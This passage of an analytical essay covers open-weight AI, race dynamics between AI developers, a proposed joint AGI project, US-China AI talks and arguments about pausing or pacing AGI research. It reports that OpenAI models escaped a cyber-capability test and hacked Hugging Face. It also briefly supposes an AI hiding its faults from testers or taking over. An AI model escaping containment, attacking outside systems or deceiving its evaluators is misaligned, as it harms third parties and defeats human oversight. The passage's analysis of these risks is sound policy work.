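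An open-weight model has helped defenders in at least one case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test of their cyber abilities and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Hugging Face tried to use a commercial model in its response, but the model's safeguards blocked the attempt, so the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Safeguards meant to stop attackers can therefore also hinder their victims.

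People disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

Open weights clearly have some value for safety research because they let researchers look inside a model, modify it and repeat each other's experiments, which researchers usually can't do through a company's online service. But this work doesn't always require the most powerful model, and a company could give trusted researchers access to its weights without releasing them to everyone. It is unclear how much safer open weights have made AI in practice, partly because many of the boldest claims come from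 companies that benefit from open weights.

### The companies' letter and the replies

Some of those claims are in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter published on 24 July 2026 by 25 companies led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and the Chinese company Moonshot had just released a strong one, Kimi K3. Two days before the letter, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the government to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the open letter's first signatories, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. By 3 August the list had grown to more than 270 organisations, including OpenAI and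 Google but still not Anthropic.

The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and save customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that AI will be safer if more people can test it. This last argument is close to Bostrom's point about outside help. The signatories don't answer his worry that openness makes the race closer, and they treat more competition as a benefit.

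Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. As Shepard (2026) explains in Fortune, wider use of open models could increase chip sales for firms like Nvidia. The letter also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI signed even though it had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of violating OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points this out, but is just as critical of Anthropic, whose preferred policies would favour companies that already have a lot of computing power.

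Anthropic's chief executive responded on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He said Anthropic had never asked for a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees with the signatories about access and competition, but disputes that open weights make safeguards easier to develop or that they favour defenders. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, whereas defences would take years to build. But his main concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, whether or not they release the weights. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and stricter controls on chips and large-scale distillation.

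Mandatory tests seem a better response than a ban on Chinese models, because criminals would ignore the ban. But testing before release only helps if governments can block a dangerous model, and an American test might not stop a Chinese developer. The Next Web reports that the White House's framework for reviewing models' cyber risks is voluntary and doesn't yet cover open models.

Alexander has become less hostile to openness. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written the month after the letter, he describes himself as neutral. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which would give people some time to prepare after seeing what the best models can do. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, but thinks the government would ban the models long before the damage became unbearable. He also thinks that campaigning for a ban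 now would lose AI safety advocates a lot of goodwill and probably fail.

This depends on a small disaster happening before a big one. Alexander admits that this might not happen with biological weapons, because attacks are so rare. AI could go from making an attacker twice as effective to making him a thousand times as effective before anyone attempted an attack.

### How the predictions of 2016 turned out

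Hibbard was largely right that frontier AI would need resources few institutions have. Training an advanced model can now cost billions of dollars, more than most start-ups, universities and even governments can afford. His prediction holds up less well for the developers who follow the leaders, as Epoch AI's estimates show:

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
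|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 used just over a quarter of the computing GPT-4 did and scored 22 points higher. It came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after that model's release, apparently with about an eleventh of the computing, although Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. If a developer trains its model partly on a closed model's answers, these figures leave out the computing that another company paid for to train the closed model.

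Hibbard's idea of detecting careless developers by the computers they use therefore works best at the frontier and gets harder as methods improve. It may still work for now, since both open models in the table used several times MAGIC's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But the public never turned against secret projects as strongly as Hibbard had hoped, and the most capable models are closed.

Alexander now says that he and other critics objected to OpenAI's plan before they understood how much training and computing power would matter. They imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone who had it become a frontier developer. In his view, people who download a model today can use it but not improve on it. This is slightly overstated, since they can retrain it for particular tasks, but they can't produce the next frontier model without enormous computing power. A fast takeoff like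 the one he described hasn't happened. GPT-4 came out more than three years ago, and its successors have improved in steps that outsiders could follow. So far this fits Hibbard's forecast better, though it doesn't settle what will happen once AI can do most AI research.

Bostrom's analysis has held up well. He expected developers with similar algorithms to differ mainly in computing power and data, and he recognised that a laboratory could publish its early work and later become secretive.

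Goertzel was probably right that companies would struggle to keep their advances to themselves for long, though the short lag could also come from distillation or rivals making the same discoveries independently. His hope that a movement like Linux would beat the big technology companies has not come true. The leading open-weight models come from companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which can stop releasing weights at any time. Meta offered its Muse Spark model only as a closed service in April 2026, three months before it signed the letter in favour of open weights.

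## Would a joint project end the race?

Supporters of a joint project hope that developers will take more care if fewer of them are competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race, which helps to show when a merger would make it safer.

### The race model

Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

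A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap, D. The runner-up has two options:

1. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).
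2. It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with almost that probability, so this option is worth almost s − D.

The two options are equally good when s − D = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = D/e. If the leader is more careful than this, the runner-up gains by overtaking it. The leader therefore chooses D/e when the gap is smaller than e, and complete safety when the gap is larger. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that, at this safety level, the runner-up doesn't consider winning worth the extra risk.

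With a gap of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 0.7. With e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the probability falls to 0.4. To win in the second case, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same amount (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so the runner-up has no reason to try.

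### Merging the two leading teams

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. If the leader and the runner-up merge into a team exactly as capable as the old leader, the new team's safety depends on how far behind the third team is.

| Gap to the third team | Probability of disaster if e = 1 | Probability of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (level with the old runner-up) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
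| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The merger achieves nothing if the third team was level with the second, but it removes the danger completely if the third team is far behind and not too hostile. Pooling resources might also widen the gap by making the merged team more capable than the old leader.

But a merger may make the team left out more hostile. If the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity, e, increases from 0.5 to 1, the probability of disaster rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Short of complete safety, a merger reduces the risk only if it increases the gap by a larger factor than the enmity.

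Epoch AI's index from spring 2026 gives a rough idea of the gaps. The best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was at least twice as far behind the leading American companies as those companies were behind one another. Merging OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would therefore have at least doubled the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, though nobody knows how to convert index points into D. This merger wouldn't need any other country, so allies without frontier companies would have to improve the project in some other way, such as supplying money or limiting what the United States could do with the result.

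### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is. They draw capabilities evenly from a range that starts at 0. The wider the range, the more ability matters compared with taking risks. With a range from 0 to 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
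|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut back on safety. The race is usually most dangerous when teams know everyone's capability, though this can be safer than each team knowing only its own when enmity is low and capability matters little.

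Extra teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

The result about information poses a problem for an international project, because its members would want inspectors to check on one another, and inspectors who count chips also learn how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to achieve.

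### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't represent time, so it can't show whether a joint project would make AGI arrive sooner. It also assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and that no team hates a rival enough to prefer a disaster to that rival winning. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that later versions could vary the enmity, make capabilities uncertain and model how the race develops over time.

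The model also leaves out several things that worry governments. Teams can't steal the leading team's AI, sabotage its computers or start a war. A winner that uses a perfectly obedient AI to rule the world counts as a success. The model assumes that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, whereas critics of a joint project doubt that anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe at any speed.

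Commenters in the online discussion *ai arms race* suggest adding a government regulator. They also point out that some safety work makes a system more effective in the real world, so teams have a reason to do it even during a race. Regulation and this incentive would both make the outcome less bleak, at least for the kinds of safety that customers notice.

### Provoking the countries left out

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a country that races to superintelligence could lose the race, cause a war, or win and then lose control of its AI. A joint project that excludes China could run all three risks.

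A race could lead to war if a state feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage and attacked the rival's data centres. The paper gives several reasons to doubt that this would happen: politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and governments might do so again if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race would also make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips are made there.

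An international project could look more threatening than a company because it would have more money and the open support of several governments, and would be trying to get decisively ahead. MacAskill's plan for Forethought lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war among the threats that other countries might make to stop the United States from developing AGI alone. China could make the same threats against a project that left it out.

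MacAskill's answer is to offer outside countries equity and other benefits that they would lose if they fell out of good standing. In the race model this lowers e, because a country that owns part of the winner minds losing less. The offer depends on China believing that the benefits will continue once the project has superintelligence. Shutting other countries out of AI-related trade would probably raise e.

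It is also disputed whether there is a race to end. *Triple Risk* argues that China's public statements and behaviour don't suggest it is racing to superintelligence, and that there is less secrecy and weaker control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States created almost all of the narrative that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. If he is right, an exclusive project might start the race it is supposed to end. However, public behaviour is limited evidence because a secret programme would be hard to see, and Chinese companies could end up close behind the leaders without aiming for superintelligence.

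Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to race because he thought a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. *Triple Risk* objects that China might attack first or might not accept the American terms afterwards, and that the United States might not care enough about safety to use its lead that way.

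The last objection applies to a joint project as well. In the race model, the leader automatically uses its whole lead to be more careful. A real project could use its lead to make more money or build better weapons, unless its rules prevented this.

### More money and more bureaucracy

A joint project could also make AGI arrive sooner, which MacAskill is willing to accept in exchange for more control over its development. Governments could fund larger training runs, promise to buy huge numbers of chips years in advance, commission power plants and waive environmental rules for data centres.

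MacAskill's trade looks reasonable if the project gains a monopoly. But members would have to spend the money first, and they might never get the monopoly. A rival could refuse to stop, or members could quarrel after paying for the data centres. AGI would then arrive sooner, and the race would be roughly the same as before.

Other critics expect the project to be too slow, and MacAskill shares this worry. A bureaucratic project might fall behind its competitors, or its managers might be incompetent enough to let an AI take over. Adding member countries would also increase the number of people who could leak secrets. His plan lets the United States make most decisions alone to keep them fast, but this makes the project less able to restrain the United States.

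### Concentrating power

A successful project would have no competitors, so customers, researchers and governments could not go elsewhere if they disliked what it did. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. He also thinks few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

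This is a good argument against giving AGI to one president. But a joint project would protect its members more than the countries outside it, because the members might restrain each other and still agree to dominate everyone else. The checks also have to be written into the treaty, and MacAskill's own draft leaves out several of them.

He compares an international project led by democracies with three alternatives:

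| Alternative | Advantages of the joint project | Disadvantages of the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| A government project run by the United States alone | It limits any single country's power, has more legitimacy, is more likely to share benefits and may have a bigger lead | It is more bureaucratic, and secrets are harder to keep |
| Private companies under regulation | A monopoly is more likely, which could reduce racing, and governments could improve security | It could concentrate power, invite abuse and reduce innovation |
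| A global project led by the United Nations | It is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and is less likely to get stuck in the Security Council | It has less legitimacy and is less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

MacAskill tentatively ranks the joint project above all three alternatives as the best feasible option. He hesitates mainly because it would be a very unusual way to govern a technology, committees may make worse decisions, and it could concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

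The joint project has the clearest advantage over an American government project, because both would be powerful monopolies but only the joint project would have to answer to other countries. Its advantage over regulated companies is much less clear, and depends on whether a race between companies is more dangerous than a monopoly and on how well governments could regulate the companies. The plan is weakest in comparison with a United Nations project. A project that included China would do most to end the race, but MacAskill thinks that kind of project is the least feasible.

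### What went wrong in 1946

The best-known attempt to include the main rival was the Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to weapons, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

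The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. It proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones first, and it refused to give up its veto. That December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the talks failed.

Each side had a sensible reason to reject the other's timetable. The American timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet timetable would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was building them.

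An AGI project has the same problem. MacAskill's plan asks outsiders to stop training frontier models while a project with an American majority builds superintelligence. Countries would have to accept the greatest inequality at the start and trust the project to treat them well later. He avoids a veto by keeping the project out of the United Nations, but also partly by not inviting the main rival to be a founder.

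Some conditions are better now than in 1946. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb then, but its lead in AI is measured in months, so it has less to give up. Both governments also have a reason to fear their own technology, because AI, unlike an atomic bomb, could take over the country that built it. Verification is harder in one respect, however, because inspectors can't count algorithms. According to *Triple Risk*, better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

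The paper concludes that proposals for an AGI monopoly face some of the obstacles that atomic control faced, but that joint research on safety might succeed even if those proposals fail. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. If one country found a reliable way to align AI and published it, the others would probably adopt it without needing a treaty or an agreement about who disarms first. But sharing the method wouldn't stop anyone from racing, and some safety methods would help a rival build a better product.

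### The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade negotiations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which doesn't oblige either country to limit training or share research.

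On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agenda that covered the evaluation of advanced models before release, human control, and a direct way to report serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. The next round was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and it isn't clear what came of it. Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September round, and officials prepared the next one through the channels used for trade talks. This may make the dialogue easier to arrange, but a trade dispute could easily interrupt it. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.

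Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a more general remark by Xi that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

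The military understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and whether a human who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is really involved. Even a strict version would restrict only how armed forces use AI, leaving both countries free to develop it as fast as they liked.

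Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says competition will continue and that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He might accept a project with an American majority more readily than one led by the United Nations, but a ban on development outside the project would still need the kind of international rules he rejects.

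In the race model, the talks might reduce enmity slightly, but they don't reduce the number of teams. The chip controls are meant to widen the American lead, but they probably also increase enmity, so their overall effect could be good or bad.

The most useful item on Bessent's agenda may be evaluating models before release, if the governments are careful about what they exchange. Sharing test methods could help both countries find dangerous behaviour. Sharing the scores would also show each government how close the other was, and Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that two hostile rivals may be safer without that information.

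## How fast should AGI research go?

Even a joint project with no rivals would have to decide how fast to go. The four main answers are to start early so that progress stays gradual, to keep up the pace because delay leads to more deaths, to speed up now in order to stop later, and to slow down.

### Starting early

The last of Goertzel and Pitt's nine measures was to begin serious AGI work soon so that it would go slowly. They reasoned that the same ideas would take longer to turn into a working system in 2012 than in 2022, because computers, programming languages and algorithms kept improving. A team that starts early has to move in small steps, and people can revise their ethical theories after each one. If everyone waits, somebody who cares little about ethics can later rush to AGI with much better tools. This is known as the overhang argument, where an overhang is unused hardware or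 knowledge that lets progress jump once development starts or resumes.

The argument assumes that hardware improves at about the same rate whether or not anyone is building AGI. That was fairly reasonable in 2012, when most graphics chips went into gaming machines. Since then AI has attracted enough money to pay for its own hardware, including much of the $725 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026. Early progress brought in investors, who paid for more computing power, which sped up progress.

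Starting early had one of the benefits Goertzel and Pitt expected, because language models improved in steps that outsiders could follow and researchers had real systems to study along the way. Goertzel and Pitt also wrote that AGI was in no danger of outpacing ethical theory, but by 2026 even the head of a leading laboratory thought AI was outpacing safety work. OpenCog had little effect on the pace, because the fastest progress came from large neural networks.

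Opponents of a pause now use the overhang argument too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ends, and people would have had no chance to get used to the weaker systems in between.

Growth rates from earlier proposals allow a rough estimate of this jump. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed by two thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the same chips would provide nine times as much effective computing after a two-year pause that stopped only training. If companies also kept increasing spending on their largest cluster 1.9-fold each year, as the bridge-power blueprint assumes, the leader would restart with more than 30 times as much effective computing, or about 2.4 times as much after a six-month pause.

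These figures are probably too high, since investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could train on them. A pause that also covered chips and research on algorithms would leave a smaller overhang, but governments would have to monitor much more. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a long pause that covers only training.

### The cost of waiting

LAION's petition gave a different reason not to slow down. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that companies and states would keep working in secret during a slowdown, while public researchers would lose their chance to examine advanced systems. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He claimed that any slowdown of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". The manifesto doesn't estimate how many lives are at stake or weigh them against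 the risk of a catastrophe.

Bostrom does both. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

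(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This startling figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice isn't only between now and never, because safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)].

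*p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk is 50% and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about seven years, by which time the risk is about 10%. If the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives no delay. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work makes moderate progress, because fast progress soon finishes the work and very slow progress means waiting achieves little.

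Other assumptions change the length of the delay. It gets longer if people dislike gambling with their lives, and usually shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better. It could also be much longer if ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing, though Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely that is. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

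In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. His reaction is a reminder that the people who supposedly benefit from the gamble haven't agreed to it, though his reaction doesn't refute the formula.

### What one year's delay is worth

A simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose 8.2 billion people are alive, and AGI has a 90% chance of stopping them all from dying and a 10% chance of killing them all. If developers launch it now, 7.38 billion people survive on average.

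During a one-year wait, 62 million people die, at 170,000 a day. If the extra safety work reduces the risk to 9%, the average number of survivors is 8,138 million × 0.91, or about 7,406 million, so waiting saves 26 million lives. If the risk falls only to 9.5%, the average is 7,365 million, and waiting results in 15 million more deaths.

The two choices are equally good if the risk falls by about 0.69 percentage points. Changing one assumption at a time moves this break-even point a long way.

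| Assumption | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| The example above | 0.69 percentage points |
| AGI would prevent only half of the year's deaths | 0.34 points |
| 2.5% of people die each year, as in Bostrom's formula | 2.3 points |
| 100 billion future people count as well | 0.05 points |

The death rate matters because Bostrom's formula spreads deaths evenly over a 40-year life expectancy. It therefore counts about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting, more than three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 a day implies. This simplification makes little difference to the choice between now and never, but it overstates the harm of short delays. If the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives no delay, but it would give a delay of almost five years if it used today's actual death rate, held constant.

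The answer also depends on what rivals do. Suppose that during the year's delay there is a 10% chance that a careless rival launches first, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Even if the careful developer's own risk falls to 9%, the overall risk is 10.1%, and waiting increases the danger. Supporters of a slowdown therefore need an agreement or some other way to slow rivals down.

Counting future generations changes the result most. If a catastrophe would prevent the births of 100 billion people, even a very small reduction in risk is worth a year's delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive today, and he says in a preface to the online version that finding the best timing overall would require considering other factors too. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be best overall if they made extinction less likely.

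Counting future people doesn't justify delaying AGI for ever, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these dangers against the risk from AGI. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves humanity's chances by more than the year's other dangers reduce them. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent from AGI.

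All these calculations depend on an estimate of how fast safety work reduces the risk, and nobody has a reliable one, so they are more useful for finding out why two people disagree than for choosing a date.

### Jobs, surveillance and wealth

The calculations count every outcome except a catastrophe as a success. But people could survive AGI and still lose their jobs, live under constant surveillance or see a few owners take most of the wealth. Amodei's January 2026 essay warned of repression by autocratic states, as well as AI seizing power and individuals making biological weapons, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*.

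Bostrom's first model can include these harms by assuming a lower quality of life after AGI. If people lived for 1,400 years, this would hardly matter, because even a mediocre life of that length adds up to more than 40 good years. But if AGI added only 20 years, making life a fifth worse would lower the highest acceptable risk from 33% to 17%. If life became more than a third worse, launching AGI would be a mistake even with no risk of catastrophe. An average also doesn't show who loses, such as people without jobs who may not be able to afford the new medicine.

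A slower pace could give workers time to find other jobs and governments time to change taxes and welfare. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of politics with the speed of AI, which he says has gone in about four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But extra time helps only if legislatures use it, since otherwise it would delay the job losses without much reducing them.

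Slowing down could make some of these harms worse. Bostrom warns that the powers needed to enforce a long pause could make society more totalitarian, and rules written around the biggest laboratories might protect them from competitors. Governments can also already use existing models for surveillance. These harms seem to call mainly for laws on how people use AI and who owns it. They are more certain than a catastrophe and affect people sooner, but governments can usually correct them later, whereas human extinction would be permanent.

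### Speeding up in order to stop

MacAskill would accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control, on the assumption that time is more valuable at some stages than at others. He thinks the most valuable months come once AI has begun to improve AI rapidly, which is when his project would use its lead to pause for a few months at a time.

Training runs three to ten times larger than a rival's could plausibly give a developer a lead of about seven to fourteen months. This assumes that the rival's training runs grow 2.4-fold a year and that its algorithms improve as quickly as Scher and colleagues estimate. The bridge-power blueprint projects that growth rate for spending on a leading training run, compared with 1.9-fold for spending on clusters. The rival would catch up much sooner if it stole the model.

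Bostrom's more detailed model supports late pauses. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help. He therefore expects safety research to progress very rapidly for a few weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year, with diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI sooner than expected and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

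But the rapid progress at the end is an assumption of the model. Suppose a project reaches AGI a year early and gets a six-month pause in return. It exchanges a year of ordinary safety work for half a year of late work, which makes AGI safer only if late work reduces the risk more than twice as fast. Late work could even be harder if the new system hides its faults from its testers.

The leader must also be willing to stop. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using its lead to pause, because this requires no new law and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he finds it unclear who is ahead, and any lead is only a few months. An international monopoly would have more time, but it might keep putting off the launch. MacAskill's project could therefore pause too briefly if it still had rivals, or for too long if it had none.

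### Fixed pauses and conditional bans

People who want to slow AI down ask for three different things. A fixed pause has an end date, a conditional ban lasts until developers meet certain conditions, and a managed pace lets development continue but limits its speed.

The best-known call for a fixed pause is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Musk, Wozniak and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

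No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk launched xAI that July. The letter got many more people talking about the dangers, but the length of the six-month pause was arbitrary. The laboratories could have resumed afterwards without having made anything safer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. His argument supports Goertzel and Pitt's view that ethical theory and AGI have to develop together. It is less persuasive against the letter's other aim of agreeing on common rules and audits, which the laboratories could have done without a dangerous model to study.

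A pause can also depend on what a model can do. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers stop when tests find dangerous capabilities. This avoids stopping too early, but it requires tests that detect the danger in time.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

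These conditions fit the problem better than a date does, but the statement doesn't specify who would decide when they had been met. The ban might end while the danger was still serious if "consensus" could be reached despite objections from a small minority of scientists, or last for ever if it required near unanimity. Bostrom fears a permanent ban because a strict global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue.

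No international ban had followed by early December 2026. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill is stricter than the statement, which allows that superintelligence may one day be safe enough to build.

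### A managed pace

On 28 July 2026, people who work at the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that it had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause, and that they thought no company or country could slow the research alone.

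OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to slow it down is a good response. They remain uncertain but recommend preparing in ways that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. This seems sensible, because governments can slow the research only if someone has already developed a way to do so, and developing one doesn't oblige them to use it.

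Amodei asked for more in September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had started to speed up its own development that summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
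2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
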